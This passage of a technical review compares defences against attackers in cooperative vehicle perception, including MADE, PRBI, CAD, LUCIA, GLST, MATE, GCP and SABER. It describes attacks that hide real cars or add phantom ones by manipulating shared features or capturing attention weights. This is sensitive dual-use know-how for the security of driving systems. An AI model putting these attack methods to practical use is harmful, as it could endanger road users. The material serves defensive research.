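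On V2X-Sim, MADE caught about 95 per cent of attackers at the two larger attack strengths and 59 per cent at the smallest. It wrongly rejected between 5.5 and 7.6 per cent of honest senders. At the middle strength, AP at 0.5 overlap was 0.364 without a defence, 0.524 with ROBOSAC and 0.585 with MADE. A perfect detector would have reached 0.598.

MADE lowered AP much more on the real-road DAIR-V2X data, where the roadside unit is the only collaborator. With no attacker present, AP fell from 0.650 to 0.606 when MADE was used. The vehicle alone scored 0.594, so the defence removed about four-fifths of the benefit of collaboration. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would not normally cause such a large loss. The box test alone left AP almost unchanged at 0.649, so the feature test probably rejected far more honest messages than intended, or rejected the most useful ones.

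This matters because most vehicles will meet honest collaborators far more often than attackers. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that MADE comes close to perfect detection during an attack, where it scored 0.592 on the same data. A vehicle that ignored the roadside unit would have done slightly better.

Attackers can also get past separate tests of each sender by working together. Each can do too little damage to fail its own test, but together they can do serious damage. When all three collaborators on V2X-Sim coordinated their changes, average precision (AP) with MADE was 0.440, lower than the 0.496 for the ego vehicle alone.

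### PRBI: when the ego vehicle may be wrong

The three methods above use the ego vehicle's own view as the reference. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this view may also be false, for example because an attacker fires laser pulses into the ego vehicle's lidar. Its method, PRBI, instead compares the current detections with the last set it accepted.

The comparison uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matched boxes divided by the number of distinct objects in the two lists. If two frames each contain ten boxes and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. In tests on V2X-Sim, successive honest frames scored about 0.8, while attacked frames rarely exceeded 0.3. PRBI investigates when the score falls below 0.35.

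It then divides all vehicles into two groups, the most suspicious vehicles and the rest. It fuses the information from each group separately and compares both results with the reference. Every vehicle in a group gets that group's pass or failure for the frame.

PRBI uses this record to estimate the number of attackers, *m*:

m = log₂(number of results / number of passes)

The formula comes from random grouping. If a coin toss decides whether each vehicle joins a group, each attacker stays out with probability one half, and *k* attackers all stay out with probability 1/2^k. Five vehicles and four frames give 20 results, and if five of those are passes, the estimated number of attackers is log₂(20/5), or two.

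The grouping is only pseudo-random, because the estimate determines how many suspects go into the first group. If the estimate is too low, an attacker remains in the second group, both groups fail and the estimate rises. Once the first group holds all the attackers, the second passes and the estimate falls. Assuming every group with an attacker fails, Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate settles at the true number of attackers when the method rounds down to choose the group size.

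To decide which vehicles are the attackers, PRBI applies a form of Bayes' rule:

new score = P(failure | vehicle is honest) × prior / P(failure)

The first term is the share of failures among the other vehicles' results, and the last is the share of failures among all results. The prior is 0.35 times the vehicle's previous score plus 0.65 times its own pass rate.

Suppose over four frames two attackers always fail and three honest vehicles each fail once, giving 11 failures in 20 results. For one honest vehicle, the first term is 10/16 and the last is 11/20. If its previous score was 0.7, its prior is 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.75, or about 0.73. Its new score is then about 0.83. The attackers have never passed, so their scores stay at zero. Yu and colleagues call the score a probability, but their formula can produce values above 1, so it is safer to treat it as a ranking.

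With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame. It normally makes two, but needs more if both groups contain an attacker in the first suspicious frame. It identified every attacker in all these tests, but with two attackers among the five, it wrongly flagged honest vehicles at a rate of 4 to 11 per cent, depending on the settings.

According to the paper's abstract, PRBI restored detection precision to between 79.4 and 86.9 per cent of its pre-attack level. In the results section, the same figures are given as the share of lost precision that PRBI recovered, and the detailed scores are consistent with this. Under PGD, for example, AP at 0.5 overlap fell from 0.807 to 0.170, and PRBI raised it to 0.689, compared with 0.564 for the ego vehicle alone.

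PRBI runs a fixed number of checks per frame, but it takes longer to find the attackers when there are more vehicles. Its estimate took about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, that is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds, and some vehicles may join or leave in that time. PRBI assumes that the first frame is correct and that the set of attackers does not change.

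Yu and colleagues respond to the problem of false alarms by arguing that later frames can correct a mistake made in one frame. This is an advantage over a single test, but the ego vehicle may have needed the rejected message immediately.

### One false object in an honest message

ROBOSAC, CP-Guard, MADE and PRBI all evaluate a sender by its effect on the whole scene. They were tested against attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible, but an attacker who wants to cause a crash may need to change only one object.

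Suppose the ego vehicle detects ten objects by itself. If honest collaborators confirm them and reveal ten more behind buildings, the Jaccard similarity between the ego vehicle's own detections and the combined detections is 10/20, or 0.5. If an attacker confirms the ten and adds one phantom object, the similarity is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the attacker instead hides one of the ten, it is 9/10, or 0.9. Any similarity threshold that rejects either attack also rejects the honest collaborators.

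MADE's box test is better at accepting honest messages that add new objects, because new boxes add almost nothing to its loss. For the same reason, it would probably miss a phantom object where the ego vehicle cannot see. The feature test might detect the phantom, but Zhao and colleagues did not report testing this case.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a subtle but dangerous change to the detections might get past ROBOSAC, but said they knew of no such attack. Later in 2023, *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) described one. The attacker edits its own lidar scan to add or remove a car, computes the resulting features, and adjusts them to strengthen the effect on the ego vehicle's detector. It changes only the features within a five-metre square around the target, and prepares each change one frame ahead so the message arrives on time.

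In simulated scenes, this attack created a phantom in 90 per cent of attempts and hid a real car in 99 per cent. Average precision elsewhere in the scene fell by only 2 and 4 per cent respectively. The earlier attack by Tu and colleagues added an average of 56 false boxes per frame, which any of the whole-scene tests should detect easily.

Yu and colleagues defend PRBI's threshold by arguing that an attack that leaves the similarity score high has not significantly affected perception, and so causes no irreversible harm. This is reasonable for scattered errors, but I do not think it holds for a targeted attack, because hiding a single car in the ego vehicle's path hardly changes the score.

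### CAD: checking places instead of vehicles

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence called CAD, for Collaborative Anomaly Detection. Each vehicle uses its own lidar scan to divide the ground into free, occupied and unknown areas, and broadcasts this occupancy map with its usual message. The map takes about 10 kilobytes. After correcting for movement between scans, the ego vehicle makes two checks:

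1. It looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It raises an alert and leaves these places out of the combined map, unless its own lidar settles the question.
2. It compares the fused detections with the combined map. A box in a free area may be a phantom, and an occupied area without a box may contain a hidden object.

In the lorry example, suppose vehicle B sees that the side road is empty and marks it as free. Vehicle A's phantom then conflicts with B's map, and CAD raises an alert. If A also marks the road as occupied in its own map, the conflict appears in the first check, but the ego vehicle cannot tell whether A or B is wrong. If the lorry also blocks B's view, B marks the road as unknown and CAD finds no conflict.

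Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that CAD detected 91.5 per cent of attacks in simulation, with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. In their detailed results for simulated scenes, detection rates were 81 to 84 per cent for each of their own attacks and 100 per cent for the earlier attack by Tu and colleagues. The attackers could falsify their own occupancy maps, which made the test harder than one with unaltered maps. But Zhang and colleagues chose the alert thresholds from the test results, so performance could be lower with thresholds fixed in advance.

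CAD had more difficulty with small objects. Its false-positive rate rose to about 14 per cent for pedestrians, because small errors in the maps can cover much of a person's outline. With delays between scans and no correction for movement, CAD caught only 35 per cent of phantoms and 15 per cent of removals at a low false-positive rate. Correcting for movement raised these figures to 60 and 40 per cent.

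The whole process took 92 milliseconds on the team's in-vehicle computer, just within one lidar cycle. CAD also requires every manufacturer to add occupancy maps to its messages, so Zhao and colleagues left it out of their comparison with MADE. Zhang and colleagues respond to the concern about blind spots by reporting that, in their simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the ego vehicle. Those scenes contained three to five connected vehicles, and coverage would be lower where few cars share data.

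CAD flags a location but does not by itself exclude a sender. The ego vehicle could therefore ignore one disputed box and keep the rest of the message, which would waste less of the honest data. To identify which vehicle sent the false data, it could take a majority vote among the vehicles, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this is of limited use unless most of the vehicles are honest.

Later work also favours checking smaller parts of the scene. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that shifts objects' positions in real time while evading anomaly detectors. It also presents a defence that examines individual objects, and reports that this detects such local changes better.

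## 2025–2026: trust scores inside the attention layer

LUCIA (2025) and GLST (2026) calculate a trust score for every vehicle and multiply it into the attention weights. This can reduce the influence of a doubtful message without excluding it, whereas hard exclusion only lets the ego vehicle accept or reject each sender. Both methods respond to the risk that an attacker can choose message content that receives a large attention weight.

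### SOMBRA: an attack on the weights

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with SOMBRA, an attack that hides real objects from the ego vehicle. It raises the attention weight of the attacker's message and makes the fused features look like empty road, either at one chosen object or everywhere. The attacker knows the fusion network and receives the ego vehicle's features, but not those sent by other collaborators. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker received everything the ego vehicle did, an assumption that fails when some collaborators are out of the attacker's radio range.

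The team tested four fusion networks on simulated OPV2V data: the attentive fusion published with that dataset, CoAlign, Where2comm and V2VAM, another attention network. They counted an attack on an object as successful if no detected box touched the object and the frame contained at most two false boxes. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report 99 per cent success with less than 1 per cent "perturbation strength". In the main text, they give the 1 per cent relative to earlier attacks, which needed changes about a hundred times as large.

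The 99 per cent figure is a fair summary of the results on attentive fusion and CoAlign. The rate was 97 per cent on V2VAM, where an older kind of attack did just as well, and 78 per cent on Where2comm. On attentive fusion, average precision (AP) at 0.5 overlap was 0.90 during the attack and 0.91 without it, so a check of the whole scene would have revealed almost nothing. On Where2comm, AP fell to 0.20, which is much easier to detect.

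Where2comm is less resistant than these figures suggest. When the attacker tried to hide every object at once, changes computed on Where2comm itself left no detections in 55 per cent of frames, while changes computed on any of the other three networks and applied to Where2comm did so in more than 99 per cent. Where2comm apparently makes effective attacks harder to compute but no less harmful. The result also means that keeping a network secret offers little protection if attackers can practise on a similar one.

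### How large the attacker's share can become

Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the attention weight α that the attacker receives in one cell of the feature map:

α ≤ e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

N is the number of vehicles, including the ego vehicle, and Δ is how much the manipulation raises the attacker's raw score. The expression follows from the softmax. If all N vehicles start with the same raw score, each has a share of 1/N. Adding Δ to one score multiplies that vehicle's exponential by e^Δ and leaves the other N − 1 unchanged.

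With five vehicles, the attacker's share is 0.20 at Δ = 0, 0.40 at Δ = 1, 0.65 at Δ = 2 and 0.83 at Δ = 3. Adding honest vehicles reduces this share only slowly, because their number enters the formula linearly while Δ enters as an exponent. With 50 vehicles, Δ = 3 gives a share of 0.29, but raising Δ to 5.5 is enough to bring it back to 0.83. Small changes can produce such increases because the raw score sums products over hundreds of features.

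The team also simulated a traffic jam with 50 connected vehicles, where an equal share would have been 0.02 per vehicle. The attacker's average share stayed above 0.25 with the smallest changes tested, and above 0.9 with changes ten times larger.

The bound is only an estimate, because its derivation assumes that the other vehicles' raw scores are about as high as the attacker's original one. If the other four vehicles in a group of five start one point lower, the attacker already has a share of 0.40 at Δ = 0, twice the formula's limit. The formula describes how quickly a share can grow, but a manufacturer could not use it as a safety guarantee.

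### LUCIA: trust calculated from agreement

LUCIA, the defence in the same paper, assumes that honest vehicles' feature maps resemble one another more than they resemble an attacker's. In each frame, the ego vehicle:

1. shrinks every aligned feature map by averaging neighbouring cells, and normalises the result;
2. adds up the absolute differences between each vehicle's map and every other vehicle's map, which gives a summed distance dᵢ for vehicle *i*;
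3. converts the distances into trust scores;
4. multiplies trust into the attention calculation twice, before and after the softmax.

With sᵢ as the raw attention score, the formulas are

Tᵢ = 1 − exp(dᵢ) / (exp(d₁) + … + exp(d_N))

aᵢ = exp(Tᵢsᵢ) / (exp(T₁s₁) + … + exp(T_N s_N))

wᵢ = Tᵢaᵢ / (T₁a₁ + … + T_N a_N)

Suppose three of four vehicles have identical maps, and the fourth vehicle's map is at distance 1 from each of them, so the summed distances are 1, 1, 1 and 3. The raw scores are also 1, 1, 1 and 3, because the fourth vehicle has inflated its own. Ordinary attention would give the fourth vehicle a share of 0.71. LUCIA gives the first three vehicles a trust of 0.90 and the fourth a trust of 0.29. Multiplying the raw scores by trust gives 0.90 for each of the first three and 0.87 for the fourth, which cuts the fourth vehicle's share to 0.24. The second multiplication cuts it to 0.09.

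LUCIA needs no training. The network keeps the attention it learned from honest data, and a fixed formula supplies the trust multiplier, so engineers can add LUCIA to an existing network without examples of attacks. The drawback is that no training step sets how large a difference must be to lower a vehicle's trust. If every distance in the example doubles, perhaps because the maps contain more cells, the fourth vehicle's trust falls from 0.29 to 0.05, although the vehicles disagree in the same proportions.

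### Results with one attacker

The table shows how often SOMBRA hid an object when the ego vehicle had no defence, and how often the ego vehicle still detected the object when it used LUCIA. "In view" means that the object was visible to the ego vehicle's own lidar. The last column gives results for an attacker who knows about LUCIA.

| Network | No defence: object in view hidden (%) | LUCIA: in view, detected (%) | LUCIA: out of view, detected (%) | LUCIA, informed attacker: detected (%) |
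|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive fusion | 99.6 | 94.0 | 52.8 | 86.7 |
| CoAlign | 99.1 | 94.9 | 60.0 | 87.5 |
| Where2comm | 78.2 | 94.7 | 71.9 | 90.4 |
| V2VAM | 97.4 | 85.9 | 37.7 | 55.7 |

For targeted attacks, the paper's abstract gives a figure of 94.93 per cent, which is the result for CoAlign, and its introduction gives 94.69 per cent, which is the result for Where2comm. Both figures apply only to objects in view. The ego vehicle detected between 38 and 72 per cent of objects out of view. Some of these misses probably result from losing the attacker's genuine observations.

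ROBOSAC did far worse, as expected of a method that compares whole scenes. It preserved objects in view in only 3 to 7 per cent of frames on three of the networks. On Where2comm the figure was 82 per cent, probably because the attack damaged so much else there. LUCIA was also faster, taking about a millisecond per frame on the team's in-vehicle computer, while ROBOSAC added 0.3 to 1 second.

When an attacker tried to hide every object, the networks missed between 94 and 100 per cent of them. LUCIA reduced this to between 5 and 8 per cent on three networks and to 19 per cent on V2VAM. Wang and colleagues attribute V2VAM's weakness partly to an extra step that takes the largest value across vehicles, which allows a strong false signal to dominate.

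They also report that LUCIA gave the attacker a trust of 0 and honest vehicles a trust of 1 throughout the tests with uninformed attackers. In practice, the gradual score worked like hard exclusion. The formula can produce these values only when at least three vehicles take part. If the ego vehicle has a single collaborator, the two summed distances are equal, and both vehicles receive a trust of 0.5 whatever the collaborator sends.

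The informed attacker had the ego vehicle's exact feature map and sent a slightly altered copy. According to the introduction, success rates against such attackers exceed 90 per cent, but for targeted attacks only Where2comm's does. Average trust in the attacker still stayed below 0.001 on attentive fusion and below 0.08 on CoAlign.

This result is surprising for a near-copy of the ego vehicle's map. In a group of three, both collaborators' summed distances include the distance between the two of them, so the less trusted collaborator is the one whose map differs more from the ego vehicle's. At least in groups of that size, the small changes must therefore have moved the copy further from the original than an honest vehicle's different viewpoint would have. An attack that stayed closer to the original than the honest collaborator's map would earn more trust, but the test does not show whether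 such an attack could still hide an object.

### The cost when every vehicle is honest

A vehicle can differ from the others because it sees something they cannot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trust rises with the overlap between vehicles' views, and suggest that a message with little overlap is either alarming or less useful. The claim that it is less useful is doubtful, since vehicle A's message in the hidden-car example is the most valuable because the ego vehicle cannot see the side road.

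*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the LUCIA paper, measured how often an honest vehicle loses trust when no attack is under way. On OPV2V, the trust of a randomly chosen honest vehicle fell below 0.1 in 32 per cent of frames with attentive fusion and 37 per cent with Where2comm. On the real-road V2X-Real data, the rate was about 30 per cent with both methods.

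The softmax makes this likely whenever distances are large. Suppose three honest vehicles have summed distances of 10, 11 and 15. The third receives a trust of only 0.02, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between distances. A typical OPV2V frame has about three connected vehicles, so a formula that rejected one in nearly every frame would reject a randomly chosen vehicle about a third of the time.

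As a result, average precision for detection at 0.5 overlap in attack-free OPV2V scenes fell from 0.89 with ordinary attentive fusion to 0.81 with LUCIA. Leaving out one honest vehicle in every frame gave 0.78. With Where2comm, the three figures were 0.85, 0.79 and 0.75. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from two experiments whose scenes may differ slightly.

These tests also compared the feature maps at full resolution, whereas LUCIA's designers first shrank them by a factor of 32. The original setting would probably cause fewer false alarms, but Liu and colleagues found that stronger averaging made LUCIA less sensitive, because it blends the difference at one object with its unaffected surroundings. Even at full resolution, deleting one car from an honest vehicle's scan raised LUCIA's suspicion level only moderately above normal. LUCIA therefore seems better at detecting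 widespread disturbances in the features than one missing car. A later test of attacks that add a single false object also suggests that LUCIA is weaker against small changes. SABER, the trust estimator that Liu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, detected up to 67 percentage points more of the attackers than LUCIA did.

### Two liars and two honest vehicles

Each of LUCIA's original tests had only one attacker, and Wang and colleagues leave collusion to future work. Pairwise agreement can fail with as few as two attackers.

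Suppose the ego vehicle and an honest collaborator have identical maps, two attackers send identical false maps, and the distance between the honest map and the false one is D. Each vehicle is at distance 0 from the one with the same map and at distance D from the other two. Its distances therefore sum to 2D, and all four vehicles receive a trust score of 0.75. This holds however large D is, so a false map that differs more from the honest one is no easier to detect. If the attackers' raw scores are 3 and the honest vehicles' are 1, the attackers' combined share of attention is 0.88 without LUCIA and 0.82 with it.

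Adding a third identical attacker makes the attackers more trusted than the honest vehicles. With D = 1, each attacker receives a trust score of 0.88 and each honest vehicle 0.68. The calculation treats the ego vehicle's own map like any other, so the ego vehicle assigns less trust to its own sensor data than to the false messages.

Attackers can benefit even if they send different maps. Softmax values add up to one, so the trust scores of N vehicles always add up to N − 1, and the total reduction in trust across all vehicles is always one. Two attackers therefore have an average trust of at least 0.5, even if both send obvious nonsense. If one sends a much stranger map than the other, it receives nearly all of the reduction, and the other's trust stays close to 1.

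### GLST: three signals and a protected ego vehicle

GLST, which He and colleagues published in July 2026, combines three comparisons. Its trust scores, like LUCIA's, come from fixed formulas applied to an existing network, in this case Where2comm.

The global signal resembles LUCIA's. To compute it, the method takes each vehicle's average distance from the others on shrunken maps, divides it by the largest such distance, and subtracts the result from one. The method automatically assigns the ego vehicle the smallest distance in the group, so the ego vehicle's own sensor data never scores lower on this signal than another vehicle's.

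The local signal covers only places where the ego vehicle's detector is uncertain and its features are strong. It measures, at three resolutions, how far each vehicle's features there differ from a reference. The reference is the ego vehicle's own feature map in groups of up to three vehicles, and an average of all the vehicles' maps, weighted by the global signal, in larger groups. The local signal combines the average difference with the 90th percentile so that an attacker cannot hide a large change at a few points behind a low average.

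The structural signal is computed at the same places, as the cosine between the pattern of features there and the ego vehicle's. It depends on how strong the features are relative to one another, not on their overall strength.

The total is a weighted sum:

t = 0.3 × global + 0.5 × local + 0.2 × structural

The ego vehicle multiplies each attention weight by the trust score *t*, then rescales the results to add up to one. He and colleagues calculate *t* by adding three signals rather than multiplying them, because with a product, one low signal would nearly eliminate an honest vehicle's influence. But the sum also gives an attacker who passes the local check a score of at least 0.5, regardless of the other two signals.

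The two pairs in the earlier example no longer tie, because only the honest collaborator's features match the ego vehicle's pattern, even though the pairs' global signals are still equal. GLST does not need an honest majority because it relies on the ego vehicle's own view, but it therefore has the usual difficulty with places the ego vehicle cannot see. If a lorry blocks the side road, the ego vehicle probably has weak features there, so the local and structural checks would skip the place where a phantom car could appear.

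GLST also scores each vehicle relative to the one that deviates most, so some vehicle always scores poorly. When there is only one collaborator, the published formulas give it the lowest possible trust, even if its map differs only slightly from the ego vehicle's.

### From one attacker to four

He et al. tested three defences against two attacks, PGD and Pretend Benign, on OPV2V with Where2comm. Pretend Benign concentrates its changes where the ego vehicle cannot easily check them. The table shows AP at 0.3 overlap, a lenient threshold, with Pretend Benign first and PGD second.

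| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.30 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.23 / 0.01 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.15 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.18 / 0.01 | 0.69 / 0.72 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but gave almost no protection against two. With three Pretend Benign attackers, it did slightly worse than no defence. GLST still reached 0.69 with four Pretend Benign attackers. It clearly outperformed ROBOSAC against Pretend Benign attacks but had only a small lead against PGD, and ROBOSAC was marginally ahead with four PGD attackers.

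LUCIA's performance collapsed because it trusted attackers almost as much as honest vehicles. With two Pretend Benign attackers, its mean trust was 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for malicious ones. GLST's means were 0.32 and 0.02. Because the two methods use different scales, the ratios are more informative than the raw scores. LUCIA trusted honest vehicles about 1.1 times as much as attackers, and GLST about 14 times as much.

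He and colleagues attribute LUCIA's failure to a false consensus among the attackers. The attackers in their tests worked independently, so any consensus was not deliberate, though they may have produced similar changes because they pursued the same objective. LUCIA's formula also limits the total distrust it can assign, which could explain much of the result. Attackers who coordinated their messages might be harder for GLST to handle too.

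Removing any one signal made little difference with a single attacker. With two attackers, every removal clearly reduced accuracy, and at 0.7 overlap, removing the local signal reduced it most.

The comparison omits an ego vehicle that ignores all shared data, a baseline that matters when most collaborators send false data. In the original OPV2V benchmark, a vehicle working alone reached an AP of 0.60 at 0.7 overlap. At the same threshold, GLST reached 0.61 with one Pretend Benign attacker and 0.50 with four. The networks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they leave open whether an ego vehicle surrounded by attackers does better with GLST than with its own sensors alone.

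The tests also did not include SOMBRA or any other attack designed to capture attention. GLST multiplies the attention weights by trust scores only after the softmax, so its effect depends on how much attention the attacker has already gained. If an attacker has 0.9 of the attention, a trust score 14 times lower than everyone else's still leaves it with about 0.4.

GLST's results may also depend on the fusion network. In November 2026, Lin, Huang and colleagues tested it with a different lidar detector in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*. On attentive fusion under Pretend Benign, AP at 0.3 overlap was 0.16 without a defence and 0.17 with GLST, compared with 0.94 when the ego vehicle used only honest messages. On F-Cooper, another fusion network, GLST raised AP from 0.21 to 0.22. The team includes the designers of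 Pretend Benign and proposes a rival defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. However, ROBOSAC reached 0.50 with both fusion networks, which suggests that an existing defence can partly counter the attack.

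## 2024–2026: trust built up over many frames

LUCIA and GLST calculate trust from scratch in every frame, so false data that a vehicle sent a tenth of a second ago does not affect how much it is trusted now. PRBI carries a score from one frame to the next, but it judges each vehicle by its effect on the whole scene. MATE and SABER keep a running record of how reliable each sender's reports about individual objects have been. GCP keeps no running score but checks whether objects move plausibly over the last few frames.

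### Why one frame is thin evidence

In a single frame, an honest vehicle's mistake can look the same as an attacker's deliberately false report. Suppose an honest collaborator fails to report a nearby car in one frame out of ten, an attacker hides the car in every frame, and one collaborator in a hundred is an attacker. After one missing report, Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 9 per cent that the sender is an attacker. After two in a row the probability is 50 per cent, and after three it is 91 per cent.

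The calculation assumes that honest errors in successive frames are independent, but they are not fully independent. A car half hidden behind a wall will probably still be there in the next frame, and an honest detector may miss it again. But most errors that Liu and colleagues measured in simulated scenes were short-lived, so a persistent error is still some evidence of intent.

### A record of agreement and disagreement

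The usual way to keep such a record is much older than collaborative perception. Akbari, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System*, describe the Beta Reputation System, an early model that turns positive and negative feedback about an agent into a trust value. It needs two numbers. The first, α, counts the times a vehicle's reports agreed with other evidence, and the second, β, counts the times they disagreed. Both include a starting value, called the prior. The trust score is

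trust = α / (α + β)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible reliability between 0 and 1 is, given the counts. Under Beta(1,1), a common starting point, every value is equally plausible. After eight agreements and two disagreements, the distribution is Beta(9,3), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. After 80 agreements and 20 disagreements, the mean is 0.79, but the standard deviation is only 0.04. The ego vehicle can therefore distinguish a sender it has checked only a few times from one it has checked often, even if their scores are similar.

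Simple counting has an obvious weakness. A vehicle that sends one accurate report per frame for a minute, at ten frames a second, has a record of Beta(601,1). It could then lie in every frame for another minute before its trust fell to 0.5. Most systems therefore let old evidence fade. Before adding new evidence, they move both counts a fraction ρ of the way back to their starting values:

α ← (1 − ρ)α + ρα₀, and β ← (1 − ρ)β + ρβ₀

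With ρ = 0.1, the record never holds more than about ten frames' worth of evidence. The same vehicle's trust would level off at 0.92 and fall below 0.5 after seven false frames. Forgetting also helps an attacker, because seven honest frames are enough to bring a thoroughly distrusted vehicle back above 0.5.

### MATE: trust in vehicles and trust in objects

To judge whether a report is accurate, the ego vehicle needs to know which objects exist, but it learns that partly from the reports. Tracking software normally handles existence separately, following each object across frames as a "track" and scoring how likely it is to be real. In *Bayesian Methods for Trust in Collaborative Multi-Agent Autonomy*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2024) found that even a few compromised agents could seriously distort this score. They proposed estimating trust in the agents as well.

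*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents the fuller version, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE), designed for networks such as those of a smart city. MATE models trust as a quantity that changes over time and that the receiver can only infer from noisy evidence. It keeps a Beta distribution for each vehicle and each track, and it works in five stages.

1. **Prior.** Every vehicle and every new track gets starting values. An operator with reason to trust a particular sender can give it a higher start, which matters when few agents take part and there is little evidence to go on.
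2. **Propagation.** Between frames, the evidence in each record fades.
3. **Pseudo-measurements.** No sensor measures trust, so MATE derives a substitute. It estimates each sender's field of view, works out which tracks the sender should have reported, and compares these with the ones it did report.
4. **Joint update.** MATE updates the tracks and the vehicles in turn. A report supports a track more strongly when it comes from a trusted vehicle, and a vehicle gains trust when it reports trusted tracks. Disagreement counts for more than agreement.
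5. **Fusion.** When the receiver combines the reports into its picture of the scene, it weights them by trust.

The lorry example shows how the two kinds of trust interact. Vehicle A reports a phantom car in the side road, while B and another collaborator, C, can both see that the road is empty. Suppose all three have a trust of 0.8, and the phantom's track starts at Beta(1,1). In a simplified version without fading, where the vehicles' trust stays fixed, each frame adds 0.8 to the evidence for the car and 1.6 to the evidence against it. After ten frames, trust in the track is 9/26, or 0.35. A's report therefore agrees with the track to a degree of 0.35, while the lack of a report from B and C agrees to a degree of 0.65. A's score is fairly high for a vehicle that two others have contradicted ten times, because its own reports keep adding evidence for the phantom. In the full method, A's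 trust would fall and its reports would count for less, but they would still support the phantom for a while.

MATE works less well when attackers collude, when a sender misstates its field of view, and when there are few agents to compare. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a later version that spreads the estimation across a group of drones instead of relying on a central computer.

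### GCP: does the object move like a car?

An attacker who knows where the ego vehicle sees poorly can put false objects there. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such an attack, called blind area confusion. The attacker runs the detector twice, first on the ego vehicle's features alone and then with the attacker's features added. Objects that appear only the second time show roughly where the ego vehicle is blind, and the attacker concentrates its changes in those areas. The attacker also limits changes that would disturb the detections too visibly.

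GCP, the defence in the same paper, has a spatial check and a motion check. The spatial check resembles MADE's box test, except that GCP multiplies the loss for each box by the ego vehicle's confidence at that location. A loss of 1 counts as 0.9 where that confidence is 0.9, but as 0.1 in the side road behind the lorry, where it is 0.1. The penalty is therefore small for an honest collaborator that reports hidden objects, but also for an attacker that invents them, so the motion check has to detect the invented objects.

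For each box that the ego vehicle detects only weakly, or only with the collaborator's help, GCP looks for the matching box in each of the previous five frames. A network trained on the movements of simulated objects then reconstructs the path of the box's four corners. It does this well only when the movement is natural, so a large error is suspicious. A box that GCP cannot trace back through all five frames adds a fixed penalty.

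GCP combines both results into one score per collaborator and converts it into a p-value, as MADE does. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of honest vehicles among those flagged. With four collaborators and a limit of 5 per cent, the procedure sorts the p-values and compares them, smallest first, with thresholds of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6, the second is the last one below its threshold, so GCP flags the vehicles with the two smallest p-values. Tao and colleagues claim that the limit holds however the tests depend on one another, but the standard guarantee covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence.

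The tests used simulated V2X-Sim data with two attackers, who mixed false messages with honest ones so that a quarter of all messages were false. Under blind area confusion, GCP's average precision at 0.5 overlap was 6 to 13 percentage points higher than that of the other defences, which included ROBOSAC, MADE and CP-Guard. Under the older attacks, its lead was less than one point. The abstract gives much larger gains of up to 34.69 per cent under blind area confusion and 5 to 8 per cent under the older attacks. The smaller figures are safer to rely on because they come from the main comparison.

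The motion check tests whether an object moves naturally, not whether it exists. A phantom that moves smoothly towards the junction could presumably pass, while a real car that has just come into view is penalised because it has no history. GCP also keeps only a short history of the sender. When it rejects a message, it fills the gap with a predicted position, and after several rejections in a row it clears the stored frames. It then relies on the spatial check alone until it has collected enough new frames. A sender therefore faces a weaker test just after several of its messages have been rejected.

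### One lie among a hundred reports

Trust records avoid that problem, but combining evidence about different objects in one record creates another. MATE keeps a single record for each vehicle, based on every object the vehicle reports. Liu and colleagues point out that true reports about other objects can then hide a persistent lie about one, which they call cross-object evidence dilution.

Suppose a vehicle makes 100 reports in every frame, 99 true and one false. Its pooled record and a separate record for only the object it lies about both start at Beta(1,1). Without forgetting, trust develops as follows.

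| Frames | Pooled trust | Trust on the false object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

After ten frames, the pooled record is Beta(991,11) and the separate one is Beta(1,11). The vehicle has sent a false report in every frame, yet its pooled trust has gone up. More frames do not help, because pooled trust approaches 0.99, the share of reports that are true.

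A stricter threshold would not help either. An honest vehicle with an error rate of 2 per cent has a pooled trust of about 0.98, which is lower than the lying vehicle's, so any threshold that catches the lying vehicle also catches the honest one.

Punishing errors more heavily has the same problem, as Liu and colleagues showed by strengthening MATE's penalty for disagreement. In a late-fusion test with one phantom object, MATE originally flagged 11 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of honest vehicles. Quadrupling the penalty raised these rates to 36 and 32 per cent, so MATE could still barely tell attackers from honest vehicles.

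### SABER: a separate record for each disputed object

SABER has two tiers. The first is MATE's estimator, which still lowers the trust of vehicles whose data are generally poor. The second opens a separate Beta record for a particular sender and object, but only after repeated disagreement about that object.

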